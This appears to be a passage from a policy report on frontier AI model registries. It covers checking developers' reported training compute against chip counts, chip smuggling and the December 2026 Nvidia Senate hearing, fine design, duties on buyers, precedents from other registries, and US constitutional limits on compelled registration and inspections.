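- Tarn may have trained with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If its chips also averaged 50% of their peak speed, it needed only about 23,000. If it overstated its compute by the 10% that the 2024 design allows, it needed about 21,000.
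- It may have bought chips before the bureau restricted them.
- It may have rented chips abroad before November 2026. The bureau's published opinions said this was lawful, although Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about some earlier arrangements.
- It may have used Chinese chips, such as Huawei's.
- A Chinese cloud company may have imported the chips under its own licence and rented them to Tarn.
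- Tarn may have started from another company's open-weight model and included the original training in its total.

The first explanation alone could account for almost the entire gap. The official should therefore first ask for the chip type, the number format and the dates, and then for invoices or rental contracts. Tarn might refuse to provide them to a foreign government, but American chip makers could say which chips they had sold to Tarn's suppliers.

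DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with an early version of the US rules, and that this took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing the model's estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. This is a third of the H800's peak speed, which is plausible. The match between the declared chips and the estimated compute shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on those chips, but not whether the company had others.

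A company using smuggled chips could also defeat the comparison easily. Tarn could report that training took 290 days instead of 100, and its 20,000 licensed chips would seem to be enough. Or it could say that Huawei made its other chips. If it had no customers or operations in the country that runs the registry, it would probably not have to register. The comparison is most likely to catch a company that wants foreign customers and gives inconsistent figures, such as 20,000 chips to the registry and 60,000 to investors.

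Tarn might also publish its weights, as many Chinese developers do. US export controls generally don't cover information or software that anyone can freely obtain. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one company in Beijing, but not to publish the same weights online. A registry could record that a model was open, but officials couldn't use that entry to prove an unlawful transfer. Publication wouldn't excuse the use of smuggled chips, however, so the questions about Tarn's hardware would remain.

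### Smuggling and the Nvidia hearing

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000 chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The range is wide because smuggled sales aren't publicly recorded, and the estimate is now old.

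Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Traders like these buy and ship chips without training any models, so a model registry would have no entry for them. It could lead officials to them only through the developers that use the chips.

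Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain in which the chips reach China from "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted its chips.

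Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. He said Nvidia came to suspect that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. AP reported that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, and that the Justice Department was investigating too.

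Huang also admitted that he hadn't told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, but he denied giving her sensitive information. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to keep such a large customer. Whatever the investigations find, this is a good argument against relying on sellers alone to check their customers.

A model registry probably wouldn't have included Megaspeed, because it supplied computing power and wasn't known as a developer of frontier models. But under the 2024 design, a developer that rented chips from Megaspeed would have named it as a cloud provider. If several Chinese developers had done so, officials could have compared the compute they reported with the number of chips in Megaspeed's data centres. The comparison would have been a useful lead on remote access, but it wouldn't have shown what was in the unopened boxes.

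Remote access worries the senators as well. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work. The November rule now requires licences for all three countries, among others. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

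### Training on American models' answers

A foreign developer can benefit from American chips without using any by distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek has since said that it did not deliberately train V3 on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them.

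In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers.

American developers argue that distillation weakens the chip controls by letting competitors copy abilities that were expensive to create. But it isn't obviously an export violation, because the user receives only the answers the company sells, not the weights. Under the bureau's older view of remote software, there may be no export unless an answer contains restricted technology. For now, these disputes are mainly about breach of contract and possibly fraud. Rules against distillation would also be awkward to draft, because American companies and universities routinely use the same technique.

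The registry fields in the 2024 proposal would hardly reveal it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is well within the 5% by which the proposal lets developers misstate their training data. It would be better to ask developers directly whether they trained on output from other companies' models, and a false answer could count against them later. The strongest evidence would still be the American company's records of who opened the accounts, how they paid and what they asked.

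### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Congress is considering more direct ways to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block large sales to China. AP reports that both have bipartisan support. Tim Scott has signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

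One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, can't reply in less than about 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip might have a bad connection.

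Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies from a computer in Singapore. The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off, or an older one that lacks the feature. It doesn't identify remote users either, so if a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the method will correctly show only that the chip is in Malaysia.

Inspectors can check chips that are switched off, which location checks can't do. Huang told the senators that computers often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. An inspector can open the boxes and compare the serial numbers with the sales records. But inspections are slow, they need the host country's cooperation, and the owner can move the chips the following week. Megaspeed refused to open some of its boxes, and Nvidia stopped selling to it as a result, though the refusal didn't prove that it had smuggled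 anything.

Both methods are better than a model registry for catching smugglers, because they apply to the chips themselves and can alert officials before anyone has trained a model. A registry adds information about how much computing power developers report using. Suppose that every tracked chip in Southeast Asia is where it should be, but three Chinese developers together report far more training than their known chips could have done. Officials would then have reason to look for chips without trackers, cloud contracts under other names, or stocks of Chinese hardware much larger than they had estimated.

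## Penalties, duties on buyers, and how other registries have performed

Every use of a registry described so far depends on developers registering and telling the truth. Penalties matter most for a company that gains by staying off the registry or falsifying its entry. It might want to keep a large training run secret or avoid duties that only registered developers are likely to face.

Such a company would compare its gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose Calder, the fictional developer from earlier sections, saves $5 million a year on safety staff by staying unregistered, and officials have a one-in-five chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to make evasion unprofitable. With an even chance, it would only have to exceed $10 million. Better detection can therefore partly substitute for a larger fine. New York has started to improve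 detection. Spangler reports that in September the attorney general's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

### Fixed, daily and turnover fines

New York's fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. That is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company just above the state's $500 million threshold, and about 0.002% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

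The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to failing to notify the Commission of a model and to giving it misleading information. A harsher US Senate bill from 2025 would set a penalty of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme.

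The table compares these amounts for two companies, treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

| Penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, $1,000 a day for a year | $365,000 (0.07%) | $365,000 (0.002%) |
| New York attorney general, maximum for a first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| EU maximum | $15 million (3%) | $600 million (3%) |
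| S. 2938, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million (73%) | $365 million (1.8%) |

A one-off fixed fine gives a company no further reason to file once it has paid. A daily fine solves that problem. McKernon and colleagues cite the example of Companies House, the UK's company registry, which can fine foreign owners of British property for each day they fail to register. But any fixed amount a small developer could survive is trivial for a large one, so McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on a percentage of annual turnover, with a daily fine as an alternative.

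A fine based only on a percentage of turnover has the opposite weakness, because a developer with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would owe nothing. The EU avoids this by capping fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

McKernon and colleagues cite Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion for cheating on emissions tests, as evidence that regulators do impose large fines. Both offences were far more serious than failing to register a model. A court would probably refuse to fine a company 4% of its turnover for filing a month late, so the maximum fine is a credible threat only to a developer that deliberately hides a model or lies about it. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under its new power.

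### Whether New York's larger fines apply

The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is unclear whether failing to register is one of those violations. The New York State Senate's text covers a developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires. A registration statement is a document, and submitting one through the state's portal is transmitting it in the ordinary sense of the word. The act also imposes the daily fine "in addition to any other penalty", which suggests its drafters expected other penalties to apply.

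A developer would reply that the act uses "file" for the registration statement and "transmit" for the summaries of internal risk. It would also argue that legislators had no reason to create a $1,000-a-day fine if a million-dollar fine already covered the same failure.

Press accounts don't settle the matter. Chip Dispatch presents the $1 million and $3 million fines as applying to the registration portal, but also reports that a state spokesperson wouldn't say what action the state could take against companies that fail to register. EconoTimes separately describes the attorney general's penalties and those of the registration office. The law's wording slightly favours the attorney general, but a one-sentence amendment would be much safer than waiting for a court to decide.

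The act doesn't make each day a separate violation, so a developer that never filed might have committed only one. Even if the larger fine applies, the developer would then owe at most $1.365 million after a year, or 0.27% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

The daily fine also has two drafting problems. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the act defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". A court would probably overlook this error, though a determined company could spend months arguing about it. For false information, the act sets the fine for each day that a company "fails to correct" it, which could mean every day since the false filing or only the days after the company knew of the error. Under the second reading, a company that lied could correct its entry when caught and owe almost nothing.

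Other laws make lying riskier than this suggests. Under New York's penal law, knowingly filing a false document with a state office can be a crime, and if the filer intended to defraud the state, it is a felony that carries up to four years in prison. The RAISE Act leaves such laws in force. The risk of prison may deter a manager who would not be deterred by a corporate fine. Unfortunately, it also means that a company with something to hide is better off saying nothing than filing a lie, so companies in New York have more reason to make their entries truthful than to make them complete.

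### What stands behind New York's ban

The act's strongest sanction on paper is its ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. A company would file immediately if the ban were enforced. But the act doesn't expressly let anyone ask a court to order an unregistered developer to stop.

The earlier version of the bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have let the attorney general seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025). The 2026 rewrite dropped the injunctions and cut the fines by 90%.

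The attorney general may still have another route, because the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the office seek a court order against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. Running an unregistered frontier model every day for months, after written warnings, would fit that description fairly well. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately removed injunctions from the act. Even a judge who accepted the attorney general's argument would probably order the company to file within a week rather than shut down a model that thousands of businesses use.

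At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, which would bring back court orders. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, and the registration office could limit the compute that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Failing to register isn't obviously a dangerous activity, so even this bill might not settle what happens to a developer that doesn't register.

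The bill would do more to cover developers that escape the current duty. It applies to companies that have spent over $1 billion developing frontier models in three years, including start-ups with nothing to sell. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January because New York elected a new legislature in November.

### Removal from the registry

Removing a developer from the registry for a deceptive filing, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed, would also shut it out of the market. Much of this penalty would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong. If 5,000 hospitals and banks relied on Calder's model, Calder would know that officials would hesitate to remove it over a false parameter count.

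Removal is also a weaker penalty if the developer never sells the model. Deleting the entry could even be counterproductive, since officials would lose the contact details of a company they have just caught lying. A better design would keep the entry, mark it publicly as suspended, and give customers perhaps 60 days to find another supplier while the developer corrects the record.

### The duty on buyers

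The tool McKernon and colleagues put first is a duty on business customers to check that any qualifying model they use is registered. Developers would then register to keep their customers, so the state wouldn't need a large staff to enforce registration. McKernon and colleagues mention the US tax authority as a warning of what happens when enforcement depends on the number of auditors.

The proposal to require businesses to use only registered AI models cites several precedents. Banks must verify who their customers are, pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and some US employers use the federal E-Verify system to confirm that new staff may work in the country. The registry would publish a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model but keep most of each entry confidential. Developers would also receive a digital certificate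 and a logo to display. Businesses that used unregistered models would face fines in proportion to the scale of use, rising to a share of turnover for large companies. The duty would start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

The duty on buyers works best with a buyer such as a phone maker. Suppose the company plans to put Calder's model on 40 million phones and pay $5 a year for each. Its lawyers look up the model's identifier, find no entry, and refuse to sign until Calder registers. Calder stands to lose $200 million a year, and New York's daily fine would take about 550 years to add up to that much. The contract would also include Calder's warranty that the model is registered and will remain so, and the phone maker could sue if that proved false.

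The check gets harder if Calder says its model is too small to need registration, because the phone maker can't measure training compute from the outside. It would have to rely on another warranty, which might get it compensation later, but officials still wouldn't know whether Calder was telling the truth. A public register of companies that had declared themselves below the threshold would help, since officials would at least have a record of any false declaration.

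Certificates are limited too, because they can prove that a reply came from a company's servers but not which model wrote it. The registry office would issue a certificate linking Calder's identifier to a cryptographic key, Calder's servers would use the key to sign their replies, and the phone maker's software could check each signature automatically. This would stop a stranger from copying Calder's identifier, but Calder could still register one model and serve another from the same address.

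E-Verify had a similar problem. It could confirm that a record existed, but not that it belonged to the person applying. A 2009 evaluation by the research company Westat estimated that the system wrongly approved about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, mostly because they used somebody else's identity.

A logo may also mislead people about what registration means. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the padlock that web browsers showed beside a site's address, which meant only that the connection was encrypted. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants knew what the icon meant. Google removed it from Chrome in 2023, partly because fraudulent sites had padlocks too. A "registered" badge on a chatbot would similarly encourage people to assume the model is safe, even though a dangerous model can have a truthful registry entry.

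### A firm that downloads open weights

Suppose a haulage firm in Ohio downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to plan its routes. Nobody sold the firm the model, so it has no contract or warranty. The file came from an account the firm doesn't recognise and is a modified copy of another modified copy, so its digital fingerprint matches nothing on the registry. An identifier in the accompanying notes proves little, because anyone can copy one.

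The firm would first have to find out whether the model needed an entry. With all 70 billion parameters active, training would pass 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 240 trillion tokens, far more than developers are known to use, so the firm could reasonably decide that the general threshold doesn't apply. But almost every model of this size exceeds the lower threshold for high-risk fields, so the firm would also have to know whether anyone had shown that the model makes hacking or weapons work easier, which would be difficult for a haulage firm.

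Officials would also struggle to enforce the duty. The model runs on the firm's own computers, and officials could not tell from the firm's delivery routes which model planned them. Whether the firm was fined would depend mostly on whether it happened to be inspected.

The duty would work better if it fell on a few large intermediaries. Hosting sites could check an identifier once, when someone uploads a model, and label the file. A firm that relied on the label would have met its duty. App stores and cloud companies could do the same for the models they distribute. The main gap would be models that never reach a customer, such as those a developer uses only for its own research, because no buyer would ask for an identifier.

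New York's act puts no duty on buyers, but the Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to assess the security of outside suppliers. The department could ask them to check the public list of registered developers when they do this, and state agencies could check it before buying AI services. Registering takes only a short form, so few frontier developers would want to lose New York's banks as customers by not filing it.

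### Registries with control over a market

The strongest evidence for a duty on third parties comes from medical research. For years, researchers could register clinical trials on the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, but many didn't. Then a group of leading medical journals announced that from September 2005 they wouldn't publish the results of unregistered trials. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Deborah Zarin and colleagues found that the number of registered trials rose 73% between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714, although the journals fined no one.

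The journals were in a good position to do this because researchers badly wanted to publish in them and an editor could check in a minute. Phone makers and cloud companies may have similar power over AI developers. But several of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models, and they can't be relied on to refuse their own products.

Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it with safety data before they can sell it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The safety sheet that suppliers give customers shows the chemical's registration number, which is much like the public identifier proposed for AI models. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, so the threat of losing the right to sell does get them to register.

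The EU's chemicals register has been much less successful at getting companies to file good data. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency examined nearly 300 registrations in detail and found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. The agency picks registrations that look weak, so the share across the whole register is presumably lower. Companies could leave these gaps because, in the early years, software checked only whether they had filled in the required fields. A company that had done so could sell its chemical while officials spent years asking for the missing tests. Some of those tests cost hundreds of thousands of euros, so companies profited by delaying them. The law originally required the agency to check only 5% of registrations, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020.

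This is the most worrying precedent for AI, because test results are also the most expensive part of an AI entry and the easiest to do badly. But officials could read every entry in a registry of a few dozen frontier models, which is impossible with the roughly 100,000 registrations under REACH.

In China, app stores must check that apps using AI-generated content have completed the required filings. In August 2023, shortly before new rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Since 2024, services have had to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use, so anyone can look it up. An app that uses another company's registered model generally needs only a simpler local registration, which gives small businesses a good reason to use a registered model.

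The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. In the first stage of a campaign in 2025, the agency dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. It listed unregistered services among its targets but gave no separate count for them. Companies file because they fear losing access to the Chinese market, not because of the fines, which the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cap at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

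Other governments could easily copy the filing numbers but would find it harder to match China's control over services, because its government can block websites and suspend services with little resistance from courts. China's filing process for generative AI also works more like a licence, since officials test a service before they accept the filing. A registry that accepts every truthful entry, like New York's, would give officials less leverage.

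### Registries with deadlines and fines

Compliance with ClinicalTrials.gov was much worse once companies and universities had to report their trials' results as well as register them. A 2007 law requires results for many US trials within a year of completion, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine violators more than $10,000 a day. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had reported results on time for only 41% of the 4,209 trials due, and for 64% when late reports were included. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, even though its daily fine was over ten times what New York will charge developers.

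The FDA still enforces trial reporting rules mainly by sending letters. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The agency doesn't publicly track compliance, so Oxford researchers publish a list of trials with overdue results in the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

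Drug companies have a better record when the FDA has told each one which studies it must do. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies completed the follow-up studies attached to approvals for nearly nine in ten drugs, and published the vast majority of the results. The figures aren't directly comparable, since they don't measure whether companies met a one-year deadline. But a company with a drug on the market has to deal with the FDA for years, and the agency has a list of which studies are outstanding.

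Frontier developers are more like those companies than like a university department running its only trial. They have compliance lawyers, they will deal with the same officials repeatedly, and New York can name nearly all of them in advance. Nearly all the well-known firms should therefore file on time. DeVito and colleagues' result is a better guide to how firms would comply with the less visible duties if officials never followed up.

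New York City's law on hiring algorithms in effect leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, which makes violations hard to find. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates have had to publish a yearly audit for race and sex bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that a human had enough say in their hiring for the law not to apply, but nobody outside the company could tell which. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

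The city did little to find out, relying mainly on complaints. It received only two in the first two years, according to a state comptroller's audit from December 2025. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. An AI registry avoids part of this problem because revenue and training compute are less open to interpretation than an employer's reliance on software. But New York State is also letting developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and members of the public can't complain about training runs they don't know about.

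The UK government's register of algorithms had no fines. Ministers announced in early 2024 that central departments would have to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they used in important decisions or in dealing with the public. By January 2025, the register held only 33 records from the whole public sector, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, although the National Audit Office had already counted 74 uses of AI in a survey of 87 government bodies. Departments have added many more records since, after press criticism and pressure from the committee. The duty was a policy instead of a law, writing records was nobody's main job, and departments faced no consequences for being late. Private developers will take a legal duty more seriously, but the UK register shows that well-staffed organisations also neglect forms.

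The US register of company owners had far stronger penalties but did little better. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, about 32 million companies had to tell the Treasury who really owned them, most of them by 1 January 2025. The fine was about $590 a day, and deliberate offenders risked two years in prison. By early December 2024, roughly 10 million had filed. Many small businesses had never heard of the law, and others were waiting to see whether the courts would strike it down. A judge suspended the law nationwide that month. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, which made up over 99% of those originally covered.

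The low filing rate is weak evidence about a frontier AI registry, because officials could telephone every likely AI company in a day. The law's fate is more relevant, because companies that had waited to file did better than those that had filed promptly. They saved the effort and faced no penalty. An AI developer that expects Congress or a court to overturn New York's law could also wait, at a risk of only $1,000 a day.

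### Staff and money

New York's office will have few filings to read. If twelve developers each send four summaries of internal risk a year, and each summary takes an analyst a week to read, the office has 48 weeks of work, or about one full-time job. Checking those summaries against logs and tests would take many more people, with much rarer skills.

The office's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who, according to Spangler, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. His background suits a registry, where the first year's work will mostly involve forms, deadlines and definitions. Cristy Phillips leads the attorney general's new unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) notes that the unit will also handle digital scams, intimate images and chatbots that fail to respond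 to suicidal users. Cases with identifiable victims may well take priority over a dispute about a developer's filing.

The office can get technical help from the state's new research centre, which will bring together more than 80 researchers, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. Chip Dispatch reports that the centre's $55 million comes from donations and capital funding. This funding pays for buildings and early work, but doesn't guarantee salaries in later years.

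The registration office has a steadier source of income. Large frontier developers must pay the full cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", and a developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office costs $10 million a year and ten developers pay equally, each owes $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. If they pay in proportion to revenue and together earn $400 billion, the same company owes $12,500. The second method seems fairer and would give a growing company less reason to avoid registering.

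Sharing the cost also gives registered developers a reason to help find unregistered ones. If an eleventh company joined the ten that pay equally, each of the ten would save about $91,000 a year. Companies won't investigate their rivals for that saving, but they often know who is hiring engineers and renting chips, and it gives them another reason to tell officials. If officials find an unregistered company, it gains nothing from having skipped the payments, because the office can charge it the amount it should have paid on top of the daily fine.

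Few states have arranged anything similar. StateScoop cites a November survey of state technology officials in which 56% lacked a dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Those officials mostly manage their own governments' use of AI, so a state that copied New York's registry without its funding would probably ask an already stretched office to supervise some of the richest companies in the world.

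New York's registry is part of a department experienced in enforcement. The department collected $575 million in penalties over the past five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). That is about $315,000 a day, nearly as much as an unregistered developer would owe for a whole year. The department's lawyers are used to cases in which the possible fine justifies the expense of a hearing, but the fine in a case about registration alone often won't.

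McKernon and colleagues argue that governments should build and run registries themselves instead of hiring contractors. They blame outsourcing for some well-known failures, including the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. More practically, they argue that officials who run a registry learn the subject. An analyst who has read four years of Calder's summaries will notice if the fifth omits a familiar test, while a contractor hired for a single year would have no earlier summaries to compare it with.

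## Legal limits on collecting and using registry data

A registry that contains only developers' contact details raises few legal difficulties, because a company's name and address are usually public already. The difficulties grow when officials want to use the entries to enforce other laws. A developer that truthfully reports its chips, owners and test results may be supplying evidence against itself or disclosing commercially valuable secrets. US law limits both what information the government can require for a registry and how officials can use it.

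### When registering amounts to confessing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In the 1960s, federal law required anyone who took bets as a business to register every year, pay a $50 tax, and list their addresses and employees. Tax offices had to give prosecutors the names of everyone who had paid. Nearly every state banned gambling, so a bookmaker who registered was in effect admitting to a crime.

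In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for failing to register and pay a federal gambling tax. The Court held that Congress could still tax gambling, but couldn't criminally punish people for not registering if they properly claimed the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The government had asked the Court to save the system by restricting how prosecutors used the registration forms. The Court declined because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the lists of registrants, and only Congress could change that.

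On the same day, the Court decided *Haynes v. United States* (1968), which concerned a federal register of machine guns, silencers, sawn-off shotguns and similar weapons. The duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained such a weapon without following the law's other rules, so they too would have been reporting their own crimes. ATF, the federal firearms agency, says in its history *National Firearms Act* that the decision made the 1934 act "virtually unenforceable".

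Congress amended the act later that year. It stopped requiring people to register weapons they already had, and it barred prosecutors from using a registration or application as evidence of any crime the person had committed before or at the time of filing. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court explained that Congress made these changes to remove the defects *Haynes* had revealed, and the Court accepted them.

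Most reporting duties don't have this problem. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a driver who argued that he couldn't be punished for leaving an accident without giving his name and address, because stopping might have incriminated him. Four justices reasoned that the duty applied to all drivers, that driving is lawful, and that giving a name and address is "an essentially neutral act". A fifth agreed with the result for somewhat different reasons.

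New York's disclosure statement looks much more like the driver's duty than the bookmaker's. Although frontier developers are a very small group, building a frontier model is legal, and the statement requires little beyond names, addresses and owners. A form that required developers to say whether they had used chips exported without a licence would be closer to the gambling form.

### Companies and individuals

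The comparison hardly matters for companies, because they have no protection against self-incrimination. Randy Braswell ran his business through two companies. When a grand jury demanded their records, he objected that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), because he held the records on the companies' behalf and no company, however small, can refuse such a demand on that ground. A Justice Department (2019) brief quotes a district court applying the same rule to limited liability companies, a common legal form for start-ups.

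Calder, the fictional developer from earlier sections, therefore couldn't refuse to report its chips on the grounds that the answer would reveal smuggled ones. Its employees keep some protection. Suppose New York serves a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) for Calder's training logs on the employee listed as the company's registry contact. She has to hand over the logs, even if they show that she broke the law. But prosecutors can't tell a jury that she handed them over, and she can refuse to answer questions about them if her answers would incriminate her. The Supreme Court left open whether the requirement to hand over records also applies when a company has only one employee, since a jury would easily guess who had provided them.

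A person who develops a model without forming a company is in a stronger position. This hardly matters in New York, where the duty to register starts at $500 million in revenue, but it matters more for the 10²³ FLOP threshold that McKernon and colleagues proposed for biological and other high-risk models. At the speeds and prices assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $280,000, which a rich individual could afford.

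Harrow, the fictional group of four people training a model to help them make a weapon, could probably claim the protection too, because it isn't a company and has no existence apart from its members. If the law required them to register the model and state its purpose, an honest answer would incriminate them. A court might still require them to file. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a bootlegger had to submit a tax return, though he might have been entitled to leave particular answers blank. The protection doesn't excuse lying, so Harrow's members could stay silent about the model's purpose but couldn't state a false one.

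Legislators could avoid the dispute by copying the 1968 firearms amendment. Prosecutors could not then use Harrow's entry to prove what the group had already done, but they could more safely charge its members with failing to register. The gain outweighs the loss because Harrow was never going to file an honest entry.

### Inspections and warrants

Officials may need to see a company's records or enter its premises to check a registry entry. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes, so officials normally need a warrant or another form of independent review.

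The main exception for businesses lets officials inspect "closely regulated" ones without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating them, inspections are necessary for the regulation to work, and the law limits the time, place and scope of the inspections. An inspector who finds evidence of another crime can use it. The Supreme Court applied this exception to a Brooklyn junkyard in *New York v. Burger* (1987). In November 1982, five police officers had asked its owner, Joseph Burger, for his licence and his record of the cars and parts in his possession. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from some of the cars and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that several were stolen. The Court upheld the search because dismantling cars was a closely regulated business.

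The exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries probably won't cover AI companies. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked, and owners who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception.

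A state could argue that frontier AI is more dangerous than hotels, which the Court said posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare. But the AI industry has almost no history of regulation. New York officials also could not rely on the exception, because in 1992 the state's highest court declined to follow the Supreme Court and rejected it under the state constitution.

The alternative isn't very burdensome. The Court left the duty to keep a guest register in place, and it approved of administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue themselves on a simple form without first showing that anyone has probably broken a rule. Calder could ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena for its training logs before facing a penalty. Officials would lose some time, and logs are easy to delete, so a good law would also require Calder to preserve them until the judge decided.

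The stated purpose of a registry also matters. In Patel, the Court assumed that the inspections were meant to ensure that hotels kept proper records, rather than to serve ordinary criminal investigation. If legislators present a registry mainly as a way to catch weapons makers and smugglers, developers could argue that its inspections are criminal searches. Legislators would be safer building the registry around rules for developers, such as the safety framework, and treating any evidence of other crimes as incidental.

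### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

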